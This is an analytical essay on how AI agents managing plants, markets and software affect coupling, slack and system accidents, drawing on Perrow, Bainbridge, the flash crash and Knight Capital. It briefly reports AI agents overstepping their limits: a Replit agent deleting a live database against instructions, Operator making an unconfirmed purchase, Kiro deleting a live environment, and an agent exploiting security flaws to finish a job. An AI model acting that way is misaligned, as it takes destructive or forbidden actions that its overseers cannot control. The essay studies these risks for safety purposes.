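Working out what a combination would do requires knowledge that may not exist yet. An AI that had read Boeing's fatigue tests before the Aloha Airlines accident, one of Downer's epistemic accidents, would have had the same good reasons to trust them as Boeing's engineers did. It might have been quicker to suggest testing an old fuselage in salty air, but someone would still have had to run the test, and ageing a fuselage takes years. A more intelligent manager can make better use of the available evidence and choose better experiments, but it cannot deduce the results of experiments that nobody has done.

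The system may also grow to use the new ability. By the count above, if the manager became a thousand times faster and the owners responded by connecting ten times as many parts, they would use up the whole gain.

### The controller is a part too

An AI manager also adds to the complexity it has to manage, and it cannot be simple. Under the law of requisite variety, formulated by the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. For example, a thermostat that can only switch a heater on and off can warm a cold room but not cool a hot one.

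Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, applies the law to AI agents in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He considers agents the most complex software people have ever built. This complexity might let them handle a wide range of problems that simpler automation cannot. It also makes their behaviour hard for people to reason about, which matters most when the system gets into a state that the automation can't handle. He says the unexpected behaviour of complex control systems contributed to the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 and to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. When an airliner's automation does something unexpected, the pilots have to understand the automation as well as the aircraft, usually with very little time.

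Williams and Yampolskiy describe an older, simpler case that makes the mechanism easier to follow. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began using adaptive controllers, which keep adjusting their own mathematical model of the plant. Some of these ran smoothly for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled down again, a pattern engineers called bursting. The smooth running caused the bursting, because a steady plant's measurements varied too little to determine the model's coefficients, so the coefficients drifted until control broke down. The oscillation then produced measurements varied enough for the controller to correct its model. An operator who did not know this would have seen a healthy plant start oscillating for no apparent reason and then stop.

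Bursting happened only when the controller was running a real plant, so designers could not find it by studying the controller on its own. They could reduce it with safeguards or with still more complex controllers, though the more complex controllers brought new problems. Bursting also partly supports the argument from competence, because engineers could plan for it once they understood its cause.

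An AI might compensate for its complexity by explaining itself. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss an experiment in which a model explained a simulated household robot's failures in words. About 90 percent of the explanations were accurate. The explanations helped inexperienced users correct the failure, especially when they gave a reason, such as that an object was too far away to reach. But a wrong explanation can do more harm than none. Williams and Yampolskiy compare this with two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island that contradicted each other and added to the confusion. They also point to patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. The left hemisphere confidently invented reasons for what the right one had done, so an explanation's plausibility is poor evidence that it is true.

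### AI on Perrow's chart

Researchers who tried to place AI on Perrow's chart mostly described systems with far less freedom to act than today's agents. Williams and Yampolskiy turned the chart into a table with three levels of coupling and three of interaction, and used it to rate the risk of a system accident separately for each thing an AI controls. Their examples include a Roomba robot vacuum, the fictional spaceship computer HAL 9000, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016.

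| What the AI controls | Coupling | Interactions | Risk of a system accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| How clean the floor is (Roomba) | Low | Linear | Low |
| Where the robot goes (Roomba) | Medium | Moderate | Medium |
| Navigation (HAL 9000) | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Life support (HAL 9000) | High | Moderate | High |
| Posts on Twitter (Tay) | High | Complex | Catastrophic |

HAL's two ratings differ because a spaceship's crew plans its manoeuvres long in advance, while pressures in different chambers can suddenly affect one another. Tay could only write posts, but it has the worst rating because the table does not measure how much damage an accident would do. Williams and Yampolskiy rated damage separately, and gave Tay a low rating for it. Their damage estimates could be wrong even for simple machines. They estimated that someone who took over a Roomba could do at most a few hundred dollars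 of damage, but added a footnote about a woman who was asleep on her floor when a similar robot caught her hair and paramedics had to free her.

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues plotted AI on the chart, with one point for current AI and another for future models. They called AI complex partly because a single neural network has no intermediate points where people can check its work, whereas older translation software worked in separate steps that people could check one by one. They did not yet consider AI tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They suggested that designers keep the coupling loose by having a person confirm each operation.

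Both papers assumed that AI had little freedom to act. Williams and Yampolskiy thought that most AI in 2021 only turned inputs into outputs, and Bianchi and colleagues wrote that AI could not take on tasks it wasn't designed for. Agents now change code, manage databases and run long sequences of work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions two failures. An assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation, a safeguard Bianchi and colleagues had recommended. An agent can affect anything its permissions let it reach, so its place on the chart depends on the systems around it and may change whenever it gets a new permission.

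### Whether stronger models are easier to predict

If an AI is part of the system, the people and programs working with it need to know what it will do. They can guard against a mistake it makes every time more easily than one it makes only sometimes.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency. They generally asked a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into bias² + variance. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. They call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when the model goes wrong in the same way every time, to 1, when its errors follow no consistent pattern.

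The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They answered questions about science, general knowledge, and AI safety, and fixed real software bugs. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones but about as accurate.

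The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions but tended to err less consistently on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a minimum. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

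*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post by a LessWrong user called RobertM, objects that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. It also objects to the measure, error-incoherence, because it is a proportion and can rise while a model improves. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.05 of each, error-incoherence doubles from 25 to 50 percent. Yet the larger model has a quarter of the error and half the variance, so its colleagues would have fewer surprises to deal with. The paper's team accepted in a reply that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment.

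Another post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the finding about length. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model produces it, so the pattern might come from the questions rather than the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. The link between length and inconsistency is still useful to anyone planning to give an AI long tasks, but it is weak evidence that greater intelligence makes a model less predictable.

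Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers to exam questions reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent operating real equipment usually can't use this method, because it cannot put the equipment back as it was and try again.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents more directly, running 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Over that period the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability, which also covers robustness and predictability, improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent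 as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a problem.

More encouragingly, the newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better. Most models also handled faulty tools well, although many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues used only one software setup for each set of tasks and acknowledge that another might have given different results. Their results do not support the idea that more capable models are automatically more reliable.

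Even good models fail more often on longer tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. Average success fell from 76.3 percent on the shortest tasks to 52.1 percent on the longest. The effect of length varied greatly with the kind of work. Scores that gave credit for partly finished work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but hardly changed in document processing.

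Khanal and colleagues also report that the four strongest models varied about two and a half times as much on longer tasks as on shorter ones, while the weakest varied less. This pattern follows largely from how variance is calculated, so it is weak evidence that stronger models are less predictable. The variance of a result that can only be success or failure is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success. One of the strong models, MiniMax M2.5, succeeded on 93.9 percent of the shorter tasks and 83.2 percent of the longer ones, which gives variances of about 0.057 and 0.140. Their ratio is 2.4, close to the measured 2.6. The weakest models varied little because they nearly always failed.

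If a task four times as long simply meant four independent chances to fail, the model Qwen3 30B should have succeeded on 33 percent of the long tasks, but it succeeded on only 22 percent. Khanal and colleagues suspect that an agent that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to persist with it. The crew at Three Mile Island similarly kept to their first diagnosis. The same calculation predicts 74 percent for the much stronger DeepSeek V3, which achieved 85 percent. Stronger models may therefore be better at recovering from early mistakes, though nobody can say exactly how much harder each long task was.

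They also report "meltdowns", in which an agent's behaviour becomes disorganized, in up to 19 percent of attempts by the strongest models, and attribute this to the models' more ambitious plans. They count a meltdown when the variety of tools an agent uses over five steps suddenly increases. The figure is hard to interpret because this test would miss an agent stuck repeating one command and might count one that had sensibly changed its approach.

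*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of nine models and 10,664 attempts, reports that passing a test of the usual length reveals almost nothing about what an agent will do twenty steps later. An agent that got each step right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, would complete 20 steps without an error 82 percent of the time, 40 steps 67 percent of the time and 100 steps 37 percent of the time. A manager that runs a plant continuously takes far more than 100 steps, and no realistic accuracy at each step would be enough to prevent errors, so it would need ways to notice and undo its own mistakes.

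### When the AI's repairs fail

Hochstein worries most about what happens when such a manager tries to repair a system and fails. He was responding to Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea that AI agents should be the first to respond when software breaks. In Tane's plan, agents investigate each problem, fix what they can, and call a person only when they meet something new, giving that person the evidence they have already collected. Hochstein expects some companies to try this, and expects the agents to succeed in many cases. To make repairs, the agents need permission to change the system without asking.

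He argues that the agents will one day meet a problem too complex for them, try to fix it anyway, and make it worse. People will step in only after several repairs have failed, and they will then have to understand the original fault, what each repair did, and why the agents tried it. The agents may still be making changes while the people work. The operators at Three Mile Island also altered the readings they were trying to interpret, but they knew what actions they had taken.

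Hochstein does not think better models will remove this danger. People have long practice in predicting their colleagues, but he expects more advanced agents to behave in more complex ways without becoming more human. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in influenced this view. He observes that anyone would call a colleague unreasonable for using unknown software flaws to get around the company's security to finish a job.

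His scenario is a forecast, and he gives no example of such an incident. Whether it comes true depends partly on whether agents can tell when to stop and call for help, as Tane's plan requires. Rabanser and colleagues tested a similar ability by checking whether agents were more confident about tasks they got right than about tasks they got wrong. Recent models had generally improved at this on customer service tasks, which follow set rules, but not noticeably on more open-ended assistant tasks, where some of the newest models had become worse. A fault that nobody has seen before is more like the open-ended tasks, so agents may be least likely to call for help with unfamiliar faults, even though that is where they need it most.

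Companies could reduce the danger by recording every change that agents make and giving staff a way to stop all the agents at once. Staff could then reconstruct what the agents had done, but they would still have to find the original fault, which the agents had failed to fix when the system was simpler.

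## Whether AI management would loosen or tighten coupling

AI management can loosen or tighten a system's coupling. Software that finds a fault in seconds leaves more time to fix it, but the owner may be tempted by that speed to hold less stock, employ fewer people and stop waiting for anyone's approval. Those changes tighten coupling, which leaves people less time to untangle an AI's failed repairs.

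### Perrow's marks under AI management

Tightly coupled processes cannot be delayed. No manager can slow radioactive decay, but a quicker diagnosis leaves more time for the repair. At Three Mile Island, software that checked the emergency valves whenever the pumps started could have found them closed almost at once. But automatic control can also leave people less time to respond. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it. If a tank leaks slowly and the controller keeps refilling it, for example, the level looks normal, so nobody notices the leak until it is too large for the refilling to keep up.

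The steps of a tightly coupled process must also happen in a fixed order. An AI scheduler can loosen the coupling by rearranging the work when something arrives late. But an owner who tells the scheduler to waste no time will get a plan without gaps, in which every job depends on the one before it. Suppose a loading dock gives each lorry an hour, though loading takes 50 minutes. If one lorry is half an hour late, the spare ten minutes in each slot absorb the delay, and the third lorry after it starts on time. An AI that trims the slots to 50 minutes can fit nine lorries into an eight-hour day instead of eight, but the same delay holds up every later lorry that day.

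In a tightly coupled system, often only one method will do the job. An AI may know of routes, suppliers or recipes that the staff have never tried, and can quickly check whether one would work. But an organization that relies on the AI's preferred method may gradually let the others lapse, for example by cancelling the contract with its second supplier and no longer teaching new staff to do the work by hand. An alternative also helps less if everyone switches to it at once, which is more likely when many firms use copies of the same model.

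Spare stock is the easiest kind of slack to measure. Suppose a hospital wants to be 99 percent sure of not running out of a drug between deliveries. If its forecasting errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 doses, it needs a reserve of about 2.33 standard deviations, or 233 doses. If an AI's forecasts halve that standard deviation, 117 doses give the same protection, and the AI may also be able to move them to whichever ward will need them. The hospital gains slack if it keeps all 233 doses but loses slack if it cuts the reserve to 117, even though it would still cope with ordinary variation as well as before. If the supplier closes for a week and patients use 30 doses a day, the old reserve would last almost eight days and the new one less than four.

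In a tightly coupled system, the only buffers and substitutes are the ones designers put in. A capable AI might help most here, since one that knew every pump in a plant could immediately suggest substitutes like those the staff improvised at Three Mile Island. Many organizations also have buffers that nobody designed, as when a request sits in an inbox overnight or a clerk sets aside an order that looks odd. These pauses disappear if two companies let their software deal directly with each other. Because nobody listed the pauses as safeguards, people probably won't notice the loss until something goes wrong.

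### Who has to respond in time

How tightly coupled a system is depends partly on who has to respond to a disturbance. One measure of this is the time available divided by the time the operator needs. If a plant has enough stock to run for 24 hours after a supply fails, and its staff need 6 hours to find and repair the fault, the ratio is 24 ÷ 6 = 4. If the ratio were below 1, the damage would spread before the staff finished the repair.

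Now suppose an AI takes over and can repair the fault in 6 minutes. The owner may start to see 24 hours of stock as waste. If the owner cuts it to 30 minutes, the ratio of stock to repair time is 5, which is higher than it was with the staff. But if the AI can't repair the fault, the staff have half an hour for a six-hour job, a ratio of about 0.08.

| Arrangement | Buffer | AI's ratio | Staff's ratio |
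|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 24 hours | n/a | 4 |
| AI added, buffer kept | 24 hours | 240 | 4 |
| AI added, buffer halved | 12 hours | 120 | 2 |
| AI added, buffer cut to suit it | 30 minutes | 5 | 0.08 |

An owner could cut the buffer in good faith. Suppose the plant has 200 disturbances a year and the staff alone fail to stop 5 percent of them, which means ten accidents a year. If the AI fails to stop only 1 percent, the plant has two accidents a year even with the 30-minute buffer. If staff used the 24-hour buffer to stop half of the disturbances the AI missed, there would be one. The plant with the shorter buffer is much safer than it was before the AI, though less safe than it could be. However, this comparison counts all accidents as equally bad. The disturbances that a capable AI fails to stop may well be combinations of failures that nobody foresaw, and with the shorter buffer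 people have no chance to stop those.

### Operators in reserve

These ratios assume that the staff still need only six hours after the AI takes over. Bainbridge gave reasons to expect them to need longer. She wrote mainly about factories and plants where a computer ran the process and people took over when something went wrong. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Knowledge of the plant fades too, and people acquire it mainly by controlling the plant and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would not have.

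Staff who take over from a failed computer also need time to find out what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone taking over after a failure has no chance to do that. If being out of practice doubles the repair time in the example to 12 hours, the staff's ratio falls from 4 to 2 even if the owner keeps all the stock.

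Watching more closely does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. They also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them if it works faster and takes more into account than they do, so they can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Yet the owner may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

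Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of every shift or, if that is impossible, practise on a simulator. She thought the plant should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought designers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they can't, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Perrow's book reached a similar conclusion about some technologies the following year.

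A modern AI could brief the people taking over, which the computers of 1983 could not do. A good briefing might save them hours. But they take over when the AI has failed to solve the problem, so the briefing may be based on a wrong diagnosis even if it is clear.

### Why owners spend the slack

David Woods, an American researcher who studies how people work with complex machines, proposed the law of stretched systems. People run every system close to its capacity, so they soon use any improvement to do more work or to work faster, and the spare capacity disappears. The resorts in Perrow's skiing example did this when they used safer slopes to attract more beginners.

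John Allspaw's *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (2026) applies a related pattern, described by Woods and Sidney Dekker, to software engineers. A new technology gives people new abilities, so others expect more of them. It also brings complications that its designers did not foresee, and people invent workarounds to keep up. The workarounds hide the complications, so the system seems to outsiders to run smoothly. Eventually a situation arises that the workarounds can't handle, and outsiders blame human error.

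In one of Allspaw's examples, an AI helps engineers write code. They produce more, managers come to expect the higher output, and reviewers start skimming. In another, a company gives engineers an AI that diagnoses failures, and rewards them for faster repairs. Experienced engineers keep up their own understanding of the system so they can check the AI, but the company does not count this as work or allow time for it. Newer engineers, who have always had the AI, never develop that understanding. Allspaw constructed these cases to see whether the pattern could plausibly fit, so they illustrate how slack might disappear but are not evidence that it has.

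Owners and regulators can resist the tendency that Woods's law describes. Aircraft carriers keep some units below capacity on purpose, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft five miles apart even when the sky is busy. A regulator could protect slack in an AI-managed plant by tying the size of the buffer to the reserve staff's response time. If the staff's ratio had to stay at 2 or above, the owner in the example could halve the stock but cut no further. The regulator would have to measure the response time in regular drills, because an owner could otherwise keep quoting the six hours the staff needed when they still ran the plant.

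Without a rule, whether an owner keeps the buffer depends largely on who would bear the losses from an accident. An owner who would bear all of them has a reason to keep it, but that reason is weaker if customers or neighbours would bear most of them, especially if competitors have already cut their own buffers.

### The flash crash

Financial markets provide a test of these ideas because computers took over many trading decisions long before companies had AI agents. Most trading programs still follow instructions written by people, so they only partly resemble AI managers. But they respond directly to one another, the fastest within millionths of a second.

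On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and quickly recovered in what became known as the flash crash. The staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). On the afternoon of the crash, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, put their value at over $4 billion and added that the markets had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe.

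Official figures quoted in Mother Jones (2010) show that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., and that over the same period investors trying to reduce their holdings, including this firm, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those trying to increase theirs bought only about 50,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling was 13 times, and the buying 10 times, the level at that time of day on the three previous days. The price of the E-Mini fell 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

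*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes a feedback loop in a market crash. Many trading programs monitor the list of orders at an exchange and treat a pile of sell orders as a sign that the price will drop. During the crash, these programs sold too, which added to the pile. Other programs, which profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from futures to shares within minutes. The market lost about $1 trillion in value in under half an hour, and some shares sold for a penny.

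At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the pressure to sell had eased, more buyers had appeared, and the price stabilized. Five seconds is far too short for a person to work out why a market is collapsing, but it is 5,000 times the response time of a program that reacts in a thousandth of a second. The pause may have worked because machines, rather than people, had to respond, although a single recovery cannot show that the pause caused it.

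### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A single firm can have an accident like the flash crash, which involved thousands of traders. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then responsible for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost control of its software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how much of the order had been filled and did not retest the function.

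When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg, which could not detect when it had bought or sold enough. In 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute, and a competitor soon acquired the company.

A reused signal and a change made seven years earlier had interacted in a way nobody at Knight anticipated, much as Perrow would expect. But the SEC thought that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. Knight also had a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the problem before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed the emails as alarms and nobody acted on them.

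After 9:30 the system was very tightly coupled. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool relied on a person to watch it, didn't display the limits that person was supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. While the orders continued, the technology staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. Hochstein worries that AI agents will make repairs like this one, but here people made it under time pressure.

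Knight had automated its trading but not the means of stopping it. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could have halted the orders without anybody having to understand Power Peg. Bainbridge thought very fast failures require this kind of automatic response.

### Adding time back with circuit breakers

After the flash crash, regulators and exchanges deliberately added slack. Market-wide circuit breakers stop all trading in shares when prices fall too far. Exchanges adopted them in 1988 and revised them in 2012. Except near the end of the day, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 percent stops trading until the next day. The exchanges also introduced a system called limit up-limit down for individual shares. The SEC says it prevents trades outside a set price band and adds pauses to allow for more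 fundamental price changes.

The market-wide breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March the S&P 500 fell far enough to trigger a halt one second after the market opened. The index closed more than 7 percent down on three of the four days, but the breakers exist to give people time to think. The news was bad enough to justify lower prices. The exchanges' review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without causing harm. The group's advisers came from large trading and investment firms, so the industry was largely judging its own rules.

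Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* reports a study of trading halts by the research arm of the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body. On average, selling pressure eased after the halts. The researchers also looked for a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so trigger it, but found that traders tended to hold back. These findings are encouraging, but they come from four halts in one crisis, and nobody knows how those days would have gone without the halts.

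In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, SEC economists Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found that large price swings that quickly reversed were less common under limit up-limit down than when there were no market-wide limits on individual shares. Their results differed by method on whether it also worked better than the simpler circuit breakers used between those two periods. Because they compared different periods, a generally calmer market could account for some of the improvement. The SEC made the system permanent in its *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market* (2019).

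The early rules also stopped trading more often than necessary. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses became over 75 percent less frequent after a change in how the system set some opening reference prices. An owner who adds automatic pauses to an AI-managed system will probably need to make similar adjustments, and will probably face pressure to abolish the pauses before doing so.

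### When each firm protects itself

A circuit breaker stops everyone at once, but a firm that stops trading on its own can make things worse for the others. Min and Borch argue that this happened during the flash crash. Trading firms buy fast price data from each exchange and check it against a slower public feed. That afternoon the New York Stock Exchange's public data fell behind by more than 20 seconds on average for several stocks. Many firms' programs detected the mismatch and stopped trading in case their data was wrong. This was sensible for each firm, but it took buyers out of a falling market. The official investigators did not think these withdrawals played a dominant role, though later researchers have disputed this.

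Rerouting also added to the confusion, because so many orders moved to Nasdaq that they overwhelmed its systems. This happened even though a second exchange should loosen the coupling by giving traders an alternative when the first has problems.

On an aircraft carrier, a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop work on the whole deck, but a trading firm can stop only its own trading, and its withdrawal may disrupt the next firm. Many firms also give their brokers or programs stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level. One firm's sale can push the price down far enough to trigger another firm's order. Firms can't prepare for this because the orders stay hidden until the price reaches them.

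Min and Borch nevertheless think that trading firms should adopt high-reliability practices. With colleagues, they interviewed people at 141 institutions, and they visited Tyler Capital three times. Tyler is a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system devises its own trading strategies. It depended on two cables under the Atlantic, which its network provider had deliberately laid far apart. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both.

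Tyler's trading system kept working because it ran on a server next to the Chicago exchange's computers, but the staff in London had lost their fast connection for monitoring it. The head of trading switched to a slower tool, decided it wasn't good enough, and used the "kill switch", which cancels all of the firm's outstanding orders. Tyler did this because its staff could no longer supervise the system properly, whereas other firms routinely do it when they are losing too much money. When the connection returned about twelve hours later, the staff checked every order and then reviewed how they had handled the incident.

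This careful response took nearly half an hour. Min and Borch note that a failure in the trading itself would probably have brought a faster reaction, but also that Knight was ruined in 45 minutes. They conclude that firms like Tyler need automatic safeguards as well as good staff. Their evidence comes mainly from one unusually committed firm that wanted a reputation for reliability. They checked what its staff told them against documents and their own observations, and reported its incidents as well as its successes.

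To protect the market as a whole, Min and Borch suggest stricter duties for market makers, the firms that commit to continually offering to buy and sell. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement for derivatives required them to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam's had the same requirement but waived it during extreme volatility, when other traders need market makers most. A stricter duty would keep some slack in the market, but it would conflict with Tyler's decision to withdraw when it could not see what its system was doing. Min and Borch accept that regulators would have to balance the two. They expect occasional normal accidents even in a market full of careful firms.

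### The outage at Amazon

A dispute about Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, concerns an AI agent more directly. On 20 February 2026 Reuters summarized a Financial Times story, based on unnamed sources, about two outages the previous December. In one, engineers had reportedly let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

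Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim about a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro asks for authorization before every action unless users set it up differently.

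Both accounts could be largely true, though they disagree about what to call the cause. Amazon's reply did not address whether Kiro had deleted anything, and the Financial Times also reported that engineers allowed the tool to act. Amazon's explanation is enough for an analysis of coupling, because it means that somebody's permissions let a damaging change reach a live service. As Amazon said, a person could have made that change by hand, but they would probably have taken longer to rebuild a whole environment and might have reconsidered while doing it. Amazon has since required a colleague to review access to live systems. This restores a pause for approval and resembles the second check that the SEC thought would have saved Knight.

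Amazon later disputed reports that AI-written code had caused outages on its shopping site, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Because the AI only gave advice, the engineer had a chance to check it before acting, but did not catch the mistake.

An approval pause is useful only if people can judge what they are approving. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, illustrates this in Military Times with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often halted with an unhelpful error message, and the operator had to press a key to continue. Operators did this dozens or even hundreds of times a day, until the keypress no longer worked as a check. Because of faulty software, the machine gave six patients overdoses,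 and three of them died. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, adds that someone can approve a series of steps by an agent that are each reasonable without seeing where they lead together. Amazon's reviewers will have the same problem if they see only a request for access and not what the agent intends to do with it.

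## What changes when the operators are copies of one model

A company could use copies of one AI model to run every part of a plant and more copies to approve the work, in place of human reviewers like Amazon's. The copies have identical trained parameters, so they begin each task with the same knowledge and habits. This could make them easier to coordinate than people, but it makes them poor checks on one another.

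### One policy, many decisions

According to Williams and Yampolskiy, high-reliability organizations manage Perrow's dilemma between central command and local discretion by centralizing policy and culture while leaving decisions to the people on the spot. An aircraft carrier's crew needs long training to work this way, but copies of one model would share a policy from the start. If the copy watching a pump shut it down without asking, the copy in charge of the whole plant would probably have done the same with the same information.

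Copies might also keep to the common policy for longer. Williams and Yampolskiy cite practical drift, the "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure". Each group adjusts its methods to suit its own work, which does little harm until an emergency forces the groups to work closely together again. A model with fixed parameters does not drift in this way, though copies that keep their own notes from earlier tasks could still diverge.

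The copies would need the same current information to get these benefits. At Three Mile Island, a copy that received only the high water-level reading from the pressurizer would probably have cut the injection, while one that received only the falling pressure reading would have kept it running. The copies could not resolve that disagreement through their shared policy unless they exchanged readings within a minute or two. Exchanging readings would also tighten the coupling, because a wrong reading could reach every copy at once.

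The copies would also have to judge consistently despite having different tasks and histories. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports how well 15 small models estimated quantities. When a model answered the same question twice, its errors were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.906 (1 would be perfect). Some runs used different versions of the instructions, and in six models the differences between runs accounted for up to 11 percent of the variation in errors. Copies in a plant would differ much more in what they had read than these runs did.

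Agents also have trouble working together. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarizes a study by Cemri and colleagues, who collected more than 1,600 records of agents working in teams and identified 14 kinds of failure, including communication breakdowns and conflicting objectives. They concluded that better models alone would not fix all of them. Together, the two studies suggest that copies of one model will not necessarily make compatible decisions when they see different parts of a plant, though neither tests this directly. A new version of the model can also change how the whole group behaves, so *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends retesting any updated agent.

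*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes redundancy and consensus as the remedy for unreliable agents. The carrier crews also relied on redundancy, but theirs came from different people in different compartments.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers have a simple way to calculate how much protection common-cause failures take away. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. It applies to a system with several channels, each of which can do the job alone. A share β of each channel's failures strikes all the channels at once, and the rest happen independently. If each channel fails with probability *p*, then the probability that all *n* channels fail together is approximately

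β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 0.01 and β is 0.1. Two channels then fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. If they were independent, the probability would be 0.01², or 0.0001. A third channel barely helps, because it reduces only the second term, which is already small.

| Share of failures that strike all channels (β) | One channel: failures per million uses | Two channels | Three channels |
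|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 198 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,081 | 1,001 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,025 | 5,000 |

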